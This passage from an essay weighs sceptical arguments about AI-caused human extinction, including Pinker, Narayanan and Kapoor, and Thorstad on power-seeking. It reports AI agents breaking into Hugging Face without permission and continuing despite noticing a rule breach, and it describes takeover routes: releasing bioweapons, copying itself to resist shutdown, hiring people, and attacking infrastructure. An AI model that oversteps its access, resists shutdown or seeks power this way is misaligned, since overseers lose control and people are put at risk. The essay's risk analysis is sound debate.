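Alexander replied soon afterwards that his argument needs only a common-sense idea of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, a later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will pass people. He compares Pinker's objection to a 2017 joke paper in which Ben Garfinkel and others "proved" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Their mock argument is that size is not one quantity, because a snake is longer than a person but much thinner. Even if that is true, a cruise ship is still bigger than a person.

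His evidence is that skills are correlated. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call *g* and that Pinker himself has written about. Researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. The AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in either. Alexander cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in models' test scores, on subjects from grammar to software engineering.

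Models' scores on different tests may be correlated because newer models are larger and have had more training of every kind. Similarly, in a group of children aged from two to twelve, vocabulary and running speed would be closely correlated because older children are better at both, although learning words does not make anyone run faster. Someone who knows that the children are getting older can still predict that they will run faster, but this kind of forecast is reliable only for skills that depend on the same causes. Good scores in grammar, trivia and programming are therefore weaker evidence about the ability to run a secret laboratory or keep control of a country.

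Some people doubt that intelligence is a quantity. The writer Richard Hanania, who has argued that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, suggested to Pinker that years of defending *g* against bad objections have led people to imagine a single scale for every species and machine. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, from Notes from the Circus, makes a more technical objection to forecasts that rank GPT-2 with a preschooler and GPT-4 with a clever high-school student. Extending such a ranking into the future makes sense only if its steps are equal, and nobody has shown that they are.

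This is a good objection to predicting a date by extending a straight line. The extinction claim could still be true, because it requires only that machines become better than people at the tasks that matter, by whatever measure suits each task. Alexander concedes that present models are better than people at some things and worse at others, but he expects continued improvement to eventually raise even their weakest skills above the human level. His prediction is also an extrapolation, but it does not require equal steps.

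### Pinker's earlier predictions

Alexander also listed occasions on which Pinker had expected AI to stall, the first in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 the two men joined an email discussion about whether larger language models would overcome the mistakes of smaller ones. Aaronson, in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, recalls that Pinker was on the whole more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. For example, GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after a person put two there and then added another. According to Alexander, Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making such errors, but GPT-4 did not. In 2023 Pinker noted that the models of the day could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve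 exponentially."

Alexander treats the last remark as a stronger prediction than it is, since a model can improve steadily, and soon pass a simple test, without improving exponentially. The trophies are a clearer case, and Pinker's admission that he underestimated language models supports Alexander's general point. This record is a reason to distrust Pinker's sense of where AI will stop improving, but it has no bearing on his premise that knowledge of the world requires experiments.

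That premise is the stronger part of his argument. Alexander's most impressive example of progress comes from mathematics, where a machine can check a proof without a laboratory. He writes that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow.

Outside mathematics, faster thinking helps only with the part of the work that consists of thinking. Suppose a research project takes ten years, with six years of thought and four of waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 100 times faster would cut the six years to about three weeks, but the project would still take just over four years. In general, if thinking takes up a share *f* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, then

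overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If *f*, the share of the work that faster thinking speeds up, is 0.6, the whole job can never go more than 2.5 times faster, however fast the machine thinks. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law and apply it to programs that only partly benefit from extra processors.

The calculation shows that the machine would need longer, but not that there is a limit to what it could eventually learn. It may need less than the four years calculated, because a better researcher chooses more informative experiments and can run several at once. Some ways of doing harm also require little new knowledge, since people have already built nuclear weapons and studied deadly viruses. The need for experiments would therefore, by itself, mostly delay extinction. It would make extinction less likely if the experiments were hard to hide, because people who saw them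 could intervene.

### AI safety and AI doom

Pinker (2026) replied on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with the ending of *AI 2027* in which a superintelligence behaves well until people trust it, covers the prairies with factories and solar panels, and then decides that humans are in the way. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons, which spread quietly until a chemical spray activates them, and drones kill the survivors. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three.

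He also remarks that the authors gave 2027, then only weeks away, as their most likely year. This is a little misleading, because 2027 was their most likely date for AGI, and the killing in the passage he quotes happens in 2030. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, that will be evidence against their view of how fast AI improves, but much weaker evidence against their view of what a superintelligence could do.

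In his subtitle, Pinker promises to distinguish AI safety from AI doom, and he had already indicated what he means in his September letter. IT之家 reports that he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously. He thinks the way to deal with them is careful engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control, and that stories about the end of the world do not help.

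The distinction separates attitudes better than it separates research projects. A test of whether an agent stays within its permissions is safety engineering by Pinker's standard, and someone who feared extinction would want it too. Alexander also wants better safety research, but he wants an international agreement to slow AI down as well, and that would be much harder to justify if extinction were ruled out.

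Ordinary safety engineering also depends on surviving mistakes. After an aircraft crashes, investigators study it and engineers change the next one. If intelligence does not bring that much power, the same method will work for AI, because people will survive even a bad failure and can learn from it. Pinker's preference for talking about safety rather than doom therefore depends on how powerful AI can become, which he and Alexander dispute.

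Whether intelligence brings much power is a separate question from whether an AI would want power. *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), a podcast episode with Pinker from 27 November, discusses whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. Even if it did, a machine that wanted to rule the world might fail, as most people with that ambition have.

### Making things

In *AI 2027* the machines already own factories and drones when they attack. How they could come to own them is the subject of the long Hacker News post that answered Coxon in September. Its writer, areoform, blames the fear of extinction on "industrial illiteracy", meaning that people who work with software do not realise how hard it is to get anything done in the physical world, even making a light bulb. The argument can be put in premises:

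1. To kill everyone, an AI would have to produce something physical, such as a pathogen or a chemical weapon.
2. Production takes many separate steps, several of them dangerous, and instructions alone are rarely enough to carry them out.
3. A program can attempt a proof thousands of times at little cost, but a failed attempt to build something uses up materials and time and may destroy the equipment.
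4. So an AI could not simply design a weapon and have it made.

areoform gives an example from biology. Eighty-eight laboratories measured the fluorescence of the same three engineered constructs in the bacterium *E. coli*. The results had a standard deviation of 1.54-fold, which means that about a third of the laboratories would typically be off by more than a factor of one and a half. By the standards of the field this was remarkably precise. An AI trying to improve a design from such results could easily mistake noise for progress. The example is less telling for a weapon, since someone who only needs a virus to grow may not care about a factor of one and a half.

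A project with many steps can fail even if each step is likely to work. If it has 20 steps and each has a 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them work first time is about 12 percent. But people who build things expect failures and try again. With up to three attempts at each step, the chance of finishing rises to 98 percent, though the project takes longer.

Now suppose each failure has a 50 percent chance of attracting attention, and the authorities then shut the project down. The chance of finishing falls to about 34 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the argument from production depends on somebody noticing the failures or the builder running out of materials or money. Otherwise, failures only cause delay.

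areoform accepts that the worst case could happen one day, after hundreds of institutions have spent billions of dollars on standardising biological work. An AI agent that "just" did it in the near future would have a snowball's chance in hell. The post is therefore mainly an argument about dates, and a reasonable one against Coxon's suggestion that AI could kill everyone before 2030.

### The wet-lab trial

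AI companies have often tested their models' knowledge of dangerous biology with written questions. In one multiple-choice question that areoform quotes, the model must identify unexpected dark circles in an electron-microscope image of uninfected cells. A correct answer shows knowledge that a virologist needs, but it does not show that the model can help someone grow a virus.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly with a randomized trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76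 without them (6.6 percent).

The trial supports areoform's view that answering questions about virology is very different from doing virology. Nearly everyone failed, with or without AI, and AI helped less than experts had predicted. The trial is also good evidence against the fear that the models of mid-2025 could quickly enable an ordinary person to make viruses.

This result is much weaker evidence that AI made no difference. Two more successes in the group with language models would have reversed the order. That group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent of the other group, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.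 So AI might have hindered the novices a little or more than doubled their chances.

The trial also does not settle what later models can do, because it used models that are now more than a year old, and no comparable trial with 2026 models is known. A trained biologist might benefit more than a novice, because someone who already has the practical skills and a working laboratory mainly lacks the kind of advice a model can give. But a person who completed every task in the trial would still be far from having a weapon, and further still from having one that could kill every human.

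### Destroying, hiring and hacking

One commenter replied to areoform that destroying is much easier than creating, and suggested Stuxnet-like attacks on all critical infrastructure. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. An AI would not need a factory to attack power stations through their control systems.

The argument that destruction is easy is a strong reply to anyone who thinks AI cannot do enormous harm without robots, but it is less convincing as a case that AI could cause extinction. If electricity, water and food supplies failed everywhere at once, a great many people could die, but some communities depend very little on these supplies, and engineers elsewhere would start repairs. To kill everyone, an attacker would have to reach the last few survivors. The ease of destruction therefore raises the likelihood of catastrophe more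 than the likelihood of extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues answer the argument from production differently. A superintelligence would not need to do physical work itself, because it could get people to do it. They suggest that it might earn money on financial markets, sway public opinion, impersonate people with convincing fake video, and break into banks or military networks through flaws nobody else had found. If it had money, it could place orders with companies, which may not ask who is behind a well-paid order.

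Part of this is already realistic, since models have broken into real companies. But hiring people creates witnesses. A supplier may report a strange order, and a bank may freeze an account. An AI working through hundreds of people would have to deceive all of them or make each task look innocent. Human helpers would remove much of the delay but make detection more likely.

### AI as a normal technology

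Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, concentrate on what happens after a model exists. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in charge. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A new method has little effect until people build useful products with it and organisations change how they work.
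2. Organisations change slowly, especially where a mistake could injure someone or break the law.
3. An AI has power, in the sense of being able to alter its surroundings, only so far as people give it access and authority.
4. So even rapid progress in the laboratory will not bring a sudden leap in what AI can do to the world.

The best-known precedent for this objection is the electrification of factories. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned the building and the work around many small motors, which took decades.

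Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power. A very capable system with few permissions may be less dangerous than a mediocre one that controls a power grid, so they favor limiting what AI systems are allowed to do and making society more resilient. They also think companies have a commercial reason to keep AI systems under control, because customers will not hand important work to a system they cannot rely on.

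The argument that institutions adopt AI slowly explains why a clever model does not transform hospitals within a month. Slow adoption offers less protection against a system that takes access without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had not given them any role in its business. Slow adoption does leave fewer important systems for a hostile AI to seize, but that protection lasts only until people put AI into those systems, which slow adoption merely delays.

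In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published an article in the magazine *Asterisk* with members of the team behind *AI 2027*. Both groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until much stronger systems existed, and that an AGI able to do everything people can would not be normal if someone built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that alignment is an unsolved problem and that AI should not control critical systems. They still disagreed mainly about whether such an AGI would arrive soon. *AI as Normal Technology* is therefore a weak argument that a superintelligence would be harmless, but a much better argument against expecting the world to be reorganised around AI within a few years.

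People who doubt that AI will take over can still worry about AI companies. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist about to join the Harvard Kennedy School, is relatively unworried about extinction by a rogue superintelligence. In a 2026 interview, *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Shapira asks him whether the ceiling on intelligence might be fairly low and whether existing power structures would prevent a takeover. Casper fears that a few companies will hold extremely powerful AI while the public grows feeble. He supports a pause in AI development but wants less research on alignment, because he does not want superintelligent systems to serve their creators' goals so well.

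### Gradual development

Yann LeCun argues that there will be time to make AI safe because it will not become superintelligent overnight. In a 2024 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, he said he expected researchers to build systems about as clever as a cat before human-level AI, give them guardrails, and improve the systems and the guardrails together. Jet engines became extremely reliable in this way, through decades of small corrections. He also argued that if one AI did misbehave, other AI systems could help to stop it.

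This works only if AI improves in fairly small steps and people find each system's faults while it is still weak enough to contain, then correct them before the next step. LeCun's critics mostly doubt that people will find and correct the faults in time.

Swoboda and colleagues list five such opportunities in what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. People could decline to build a superintelligence, keep control of the resources it needs, stop short of automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons of mass destruction, or switch it off. According to the argument, people can prevent the disaster if they can intervene at any one of these points.

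Blake Richards and three other AI researchers made a version of this objection in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. They argued that an AI would depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so it would have as much reason to preserve people as people have to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. Only a fully automated economy would end this dependence, and the world is a long way from having one. Dependence gives an AI a good reason not to kill everyone early, but it also gives the AI a reason to wait, or to help people automate the economy, which many companies are trying to do anyway.

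Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after a superintelligence arrives would be nearly useless. It could copy itself to many places, expect attempts to switch it off, and become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos. They rely on the definition of a superintelligence, which covers planning, persuasion and nearly everything else.

That reply partly assumes what the sceptics deny. A machine that is superhuman at persuasion is very persuasive by definition, but we cannot infer from this how much even the best persuasion can achieve. A suspicious official may hear a brilliant argument and still require two signatures. Pinker's objection is that people attribute every useful ability to a superintelligence and then infer what it could do. Answering him requires showing how a particular ability would get past a particular safeguard.

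Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but they see two problems with it. People might not recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, since new models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict. Even if they did, competitors would have to agree to stop, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023.

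Events since then partly support each side. OpenAI delayed its largest training runs after the Hugging Face incident, so a company can stop at a checkpoint when the evidence is bad enough. But OpenAI had taken almost eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing. Gradual development makes people safer only if they can react faster than AI improves. Between 2023 and 2025, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete in METR's tests grew from minutes to hours, and governments often take longer than two years to pass a law. Eric Schmidt, who once trusted people to notice and turn the computers off, said in 2023 that AI posed an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

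### Delay and prevention

A delay makes any prediction with a deadline less likely to come true. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction by AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. If slow experiments and factories added 15 years to every route to extinction, his figure would be far too high, even if nothing else about the danger had changed. The delay would not make eventual extinction less likely unless people used the extra years to reduce the danger.

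The need for experiments, the difficulty of production and the slowness of institutions mainly cause this kind of delay. They are good reasons to doubt Coxon's date of the end of the decade and the speed of events in *AI 2027*. Of the three, the difficulty of production most reduces the eventual probability of extinction, because people can detect laboratories, suppliers and shipments. Pinker's other premise, that intelligence is a set of separate skills, reduces it least, because the skills researchers have measured have so far risen together.

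Of these obstacles, only gradual development could make extinction much less likely at any date. It lets people correct weak systems before they build strong ones, and it uses the time that the other obstacles provide. Its benefit is also the most conditional, because it depends on companies and governments acting on what they find.

Someone persuaded by all this could keep the rest of Carlsmith's figures and lower only the chance that humanity would be defeated, from his 40 percent to the superforecasters' 5 percent. The overall risk would fall from about 5 percent to 0.6 percent, or roughly one in 160, which is still higher than the one in 250 at which Garfinkel thought major efforts to understand the risk were justified.

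## The strongest case for declining to discuss the claim

Every figure behind that 0.6 percent is somebody's guess, and so is Garfinkel's one in 250. A competent researcher might therefore refuse to argue about either number, without saying that AI is safe. The best argument for refusing goes like this:

1. Technical people should spend their working time on claims that available evidence could settle.
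2. The probability of extinction by AI is not such a claim. It has no reference class (a set of similar past cases from which to estimate it), no validated model and no test in the near future.
3. Clever people can build a long verbal argument for almost any startling conclusion, and most such arguments are wrong. Failing to find the flaw in one is therefore a weak reason to believe it.
4. So a technical person can reasonably decline to discuss the extinction claim, even if they cannot refute it.

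This argument is about how to spend time, so it could be sound even if the danger were real. It does not depend on anyone's motives, and a person can use it without saying where Carlsmith or Yudkowsky went wrong.

### Claims that evidence could settle

A conference has room for only so many papers. If a paper reports that a training method makes models less likely to hide their aims, another laboratory can repeat the experiment. But if two people disagree about whether the chance of extinction is 2 or 20 percent, neither can run an experiment to show who is right. The worried and sceptical experts who spent months in structured discussion hardly converged, so a workshop panel of about an hour is unlikely to settle the question.

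Taken literally, though, the first premise would rule out much ordinary engineering. Engineers had to discuss the accident figures that Weinberg distrusted, because somebody had to decide whether to build reactors. Evidence that shifts opinion without settling the matter is still useful when a decision cannot wait.

A more defensible version of the premise is that technical people should prefer questions on which obtainable evidence could change a reasonable person's mind. This still counts against debating p(doom) at most technical meetings, but not against discussing whether inspectors can find a fault that someone has planted in a model.

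### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) defend the second premise in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or personal judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident by looking at similar drivers, and choosing a different group might change the answer by about 20 percent. To estimate the risk from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. None of these cases involved a superintelligence, so they provide almost no evidence about whether anyone could build one or keep control of it.

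Theory can help us assess a disaster that has never happened to us, such as a large asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is to estimate how much computation a human brain performs and assume that AGI would need about as much. Even if that assumption were right, it would only help estimate when AGI might arrive, not whether people would lose control of it.

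That leaves judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12 percent or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. Among the superforecasters, a quarter put it at 1 percent or more, and a quarter put it too close to zero to see on the graph. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, with money on offer for success, but few changed their minds. Their written reasons were mostly speculation. One was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

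Averaging such answers can produce a figure that hardly anyone believes. If nine people say 0.01 percent and a tenth says 10 percent, the mean is about 1 percent, nearly all of it from one person. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a forecasting essay contest, Bates warns that averages mislead in this way when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Bates nevertheless calculated a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AGI.

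A forecaster who cannot explain a number might ask people to trust it because of past successes. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment about two forecasters. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so would report a one-in-a-million danger as 1 percent. If they forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show, using a standard accuracy score, that the first forecaster is better.

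Roughly a thousand questions would be enough to compare two forecasters if both answered the same ones and all the questions were about events with less than a 1 percent chance of happening. But the result wouldn't be of much use unless those events resembled extinction by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint is that nothing does.

A reader commenting on their essay added that people who give a p(doom) rarely say what they assume will be done about the danger. For an asteroid, astronomers can give the chance of a collision if nobody tries to prevent it. AI has no such baseline because companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, to give customers products that follow instructions.

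Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has a method for reliably estimating the probability of extinction by AI. But their objection is narrower than the second premise. They object to using these estimates to justify public policy, especially laws that restrict what people may do, and they say they don't object to forecasting existential risk as an academic activity. A computer scientist who wants to keep the subject out of a seminar would need other reasons.

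The unreliability of risk estimates also counts against confident reassurance. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. In the discussion at AI Snake Oil, their newsletter, Aryeh Englander asked whether uncertainty didn't count against both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone could know that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about overestimates than underestimates because they think people who want to limit others' freedom should bear the burden of proof. That is a reasonable principle for legislators, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

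### Moore's reversal

In lectures in 1910 and 1911, the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed principles of David Hume's that seemed to imply that nobody can know whether any physical object exists. Moore replied that he knew the pencil in front of him existed. He could not know this if Hume's principles were true, so at least one of them had to be false. He was surer of the pencil than of any philosophical principle, so he did not need to find the mistake first.

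In a valid argument, the premises cannot all be true unless the conclusion is true, so the probability that they are all true cannot be higher than the probability of the conclusion. Someone who is very sure that the conclusion is false should therefore infer that at least one premise is false.

A sceptic who makes this reversal need not say which premise is weakest, but does have to admit that some of them are much less likely than they sound. Suppose someone gives extinction by AI a chance of one in 1,000, but finds each of five premises 80 percent likely given the earlier ones. Those opinions are inconsistent, because the five premises together have a probability of 33 percent, as in the example of Shermer's chain of ifs. For the combined probability to be one in 1,000, the premises would have to average about 25 percent.

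Moore could also see his pencil, whereas confidence that a superintelligence would leave people alive has to come from somewhere else, such as the fact that humanity has survived everything so far. That confidence may be enough to reverse an argument that everyone will certainly die, but it is much less use against an argument that the chance is one in 250. To reverse that argument, a sceptic would have to be sure that the true probability is lower, and according to the second premise nobody can be sure.

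### Epistemic learned helplessness

Scott Alexander gives a different reason to resist a convincing argument in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he reposted on his blog in 2019. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around the idea that Venus had been a comet. The book seemed obviously correct. So did the rebuttals when he read them, but then the replies to those rebuttals made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky.

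Alexander stopped believing one crank by reading others, several of whom were nearly as persuasive but had incompatible theories. Noah's Flood could not be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the professors. Psychologists use "learned helplessness" to describe how people and animals stop trying to escape after repeated failure, and Alexander had similarly stopped trying to judge these arguments.

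An argument's persuasiveness is evidence for its conclusion only if persuasive arguments are more common for true conclusions than for false ones. If a skilled writer can argue equally well for either, a reader who is persuaded has learned nothing about whether the conclusion is true and should keep their earlier opinion.

Alexander limits this to arguments in notoriously deceptive fields that he knows little about, and says he trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He clearly does not think it refutes the extinction claim, which he defended against Pinker. A machine-learning researcher who hears that a model may be hiding its aims knows the field and can ask for the experiment, but may be as helpless as the young Alexander when the argument turns to engineered viruses or how governments behave in a crisis.

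He also describes how responsible doctors ignore exciting new studies, because a large share of medical studies turn out to be wrong. They can do this because institutes sift the studies and report which findings are reliable. One person can sensibly ignore an argument when someone competent is examining it. If every AI researcher did this, nobody competent would be left to examine the argument.

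### Needles and hay

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has probably done more than anyone to give this sort of scepticism an academic form. He thinks that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and that the claims about extinction lack it. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert put an objection to him. Someone in 1750 who predicted that people would walk on the Moon would have sounded absurd and had almost no evidence, but would have been right. They argue that it is therefore worth looking through absurd-sounding predictions for the few that are correct.

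Thorstad replied that the value of searching startling claims for a true one depends on how likely a person is to recognise it, and how likely they are to mistake a false claim for a true one. Suppose there are 10,000 startling claims and only one is true. A careful reader has a 90 percent chance of accepting the true claim, and accepts 4.5 percent of the false ones. She will believe about 450 false claims and probably the true one, so each claim she believes has about a 1 in 500 chance of being true.

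Bayes' rule gives the same result. The prior, meaning the probability before she looks at the evidence, is 1 in 10,000. Her acceptance is twenty times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false, because 90 divided by 4.5 is 20. So

odds after the evidence = (1 / 9,999) × 20 ≈ 0.002,

which is a probability of about 0.2 percent. Evidence that multiplies the odds by twenty would be impressive in most arguments, and here it leaves the claim very probably false.

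The answer depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 1 percent, the same evidence would give a probability of about 17 percent, and with a prior of one in a million, 0.002 percent. Thorstad admits that by "extraordinary" he just means implausible, and that he and his opponents mostly disagree about which prior to start from.

He does have reasons for starting with a low prior. Humans are numerous, widely scattered and hard to kill. Many species last for millions of years, and he says that the only mammal known to have died out because of a pandemic is a rat on a single island. If a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, its chance of dying out in a given century is around 1 in 10,000, the prior in the example. But no other mammal has built nuclear weapons or computers, so this record reflects the risk from natural hazards, not from new technology. Someone could start instead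 from what has happened to less capable species and societies when more capable ones arrived, and get a much higher prior. That comparison is loose too, so the lack of a reference class is a problem for low and high priors alike.

Even the low prior leads to a 0.2 percent chance of extinction, which is not negligible. It is half the risk that Garfinkel thought justified major efforts. Someone who accepts the calculation may say they don't believe AI will kill everyone, but they would still need a separate reason to think nobody should look into it.

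### Thorstad on the desire for power

Thorstad also criticises the argument itself, and his criticism shows how a reader could go along with a plausible chain of reasoning and miss a gap in it. In Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the target is the step from "power is useful" to "AI will take it from us". He separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
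- Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Even among people who do rob banks, very few want to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, that AI would seek power to a catastrophic degree, and he thinks its defenders have mostly argued for the first, that power would be useful to AI.

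People often fill the gap by saying that the AI will have the wrong goals. Thorstad answers that goals can be wrong without being dangerous. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't kill anyone. He also doubts that systems trained on human writing would follow instructions as stupidly as the old examples suggest. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its output was a no, with an explanation.

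This is his weakest evidence. The model's answer shows that it can state a moral objection, but the Hugging Face incident showed that an agent can notice it is probably breaking a rule and carry on.

His criticism of the mathematics is stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain kind of model, most possible goals favour keeping options open. A system that shuts down can reach only one state, while a system that stays on can reach many, so for most goals the state that best meets the goal is one the system can reach only by staying on. This result does not by itself show that most AI systems would resist being switched off.

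Thorstad asks the reader to imagine that shutdown leads to a large network of harmless states where the system counts sheep. The system can move between these states but never leave the network. If the network is large enough, the same method of counting possible goals shows that most of them favour going there. Either engineers could make AI safe by telling it about this network, which nobody believes, or we can learn little about what a real system will do by counting possible goals.

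He thinks it reveals little, because training does not pick goals at random. When he sees an old lady at a crossing, he could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Adding more crimes to the list increases the number of possible preferences that favour a crime, but does not make him more likely to commit one.

The criticism does not address the whole case. Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* requires only that some of the systems in use seek power, whereas Thorstad asks for a claim about a wide range of intelligent agents. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments do not establish what they need to, but he does not show that AI will not seek power. He also says that a better argument would have to include assumptions about how the systems work and how people train them. Engineers can investigate both, so his paper is a reason to replace general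 arguments about agents with experiments on actual models.

### Predictions of doom that failed

People who predict the end of the world have a poor record. In the 1840s the preacher William Miller persuaded thousands of Americans that Christ would return and the world would end by 1844. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did, but famines killed far fewer.

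Thorstad gives an example closer to AI. He recalls that Yudkowsky once expected tiny self-replicating machines to destroy humanity and thought only a superintelligence could prevent it. Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in order to build one, but later decided that building one would kill everyone.

A list of extinction forecasts can contain only failures, because nobody would be left to add a success. The list would look the same whether the dangers had been small or large, so it cannot show how often such forecasts deserve belief. For the same reason, the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems that cosmic rays are harmless. The objection does not apply to Ehrlich's forecast, since most people would have survived his famine and could have confirmed it. The failures still show that intelligent people can be certain of a disaster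 for bad reasons, which makes their certainty weaker evidence.

Thorstad points out that asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war all came to look unlikely to kill everyone once people had studied them closely. Those who still put the total risk high have had to attribute it instead to engineered pandemics and AI, about which much less is known. He calls this pattern "regression to the inscrutable" and thinks the earlier findings should have lowered their estimates for pandemics and AI too.

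Earlier mistaken predictions of extinction are a fair reason to doubt new ones if the same habits of mind produced them all. But astronomers were reassured about asteroids because they calculated the orbits, not because earlier fears had been wrong, and nobody has done anything comparable for superintelligence.

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, and both sides have made mistakes. Early in 2026 the group behind *AI 2027* graded its predictions for 2025. It found that measurable progress had been very roughly 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. The sceptics underestimated progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and AI experts 8.6 percent, that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from two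 companies did so in July 2025. Pinker has also admitted underestimating language models.

These records are a reason to distrust both very early dates and assurances that AI is about to stall, but we cannot tell from them who is right about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can be skilled at predicting milestones, but warn that the milestones may mean little. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by performance in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it had hardly any consequences for policy.

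### Pascal's mugging

Some people refuse to discuss extinction because they suspect a trick with large numbers. In a story by Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a far greater reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger offers more.

Suppose the wallet holds £10 and Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the man will keep his word. If Pascal multiplies each outcome by its probability, handing over the wallet is the better bet once the mugger promises more than £10 quadrillion. The mugger can always promise more than that, so anyone who reasons this way will lose their money to any stranger who promises enough. Many people therefore conclude that tiny chances of enormous outcomes should not govern their decisions.

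One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. *Epistemics (Part 10)* (Thorstad 2025) lists proposed thresholds ranging from about one in 100,000 (the Marquis de Condorcet) to one in a million (the mathematician Émile Borel) to five in ten quadrillion (the philosopher Bradley Monton). Estimates of several percent are far above all of them, and even the 0.2 percent from the haystack is 200 times Condorcet's threshold. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers who think the long-term future matters enormously, point out that cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody calls a cyclist fanatical for wearing a helmet. Carlsmith's original 5 percent is 50,000 times that risk.

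If someone puts the chance of extinction by AI at 5 percent, the expected loss is 400 million of the eight billion people alive now, even without counting trillions of future people.

Thorstad answers that a person cannot escape the mugging by announcing a larger probability if there is no evidence for the 5 percent, or even for 1 percent. He imagines a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. It would be terrible, but nobody should give it a 1 percent chance merely because they cannot rule it out. There are countless strange futures and most of them exclude one another, so nearly all must have very low probabilities.

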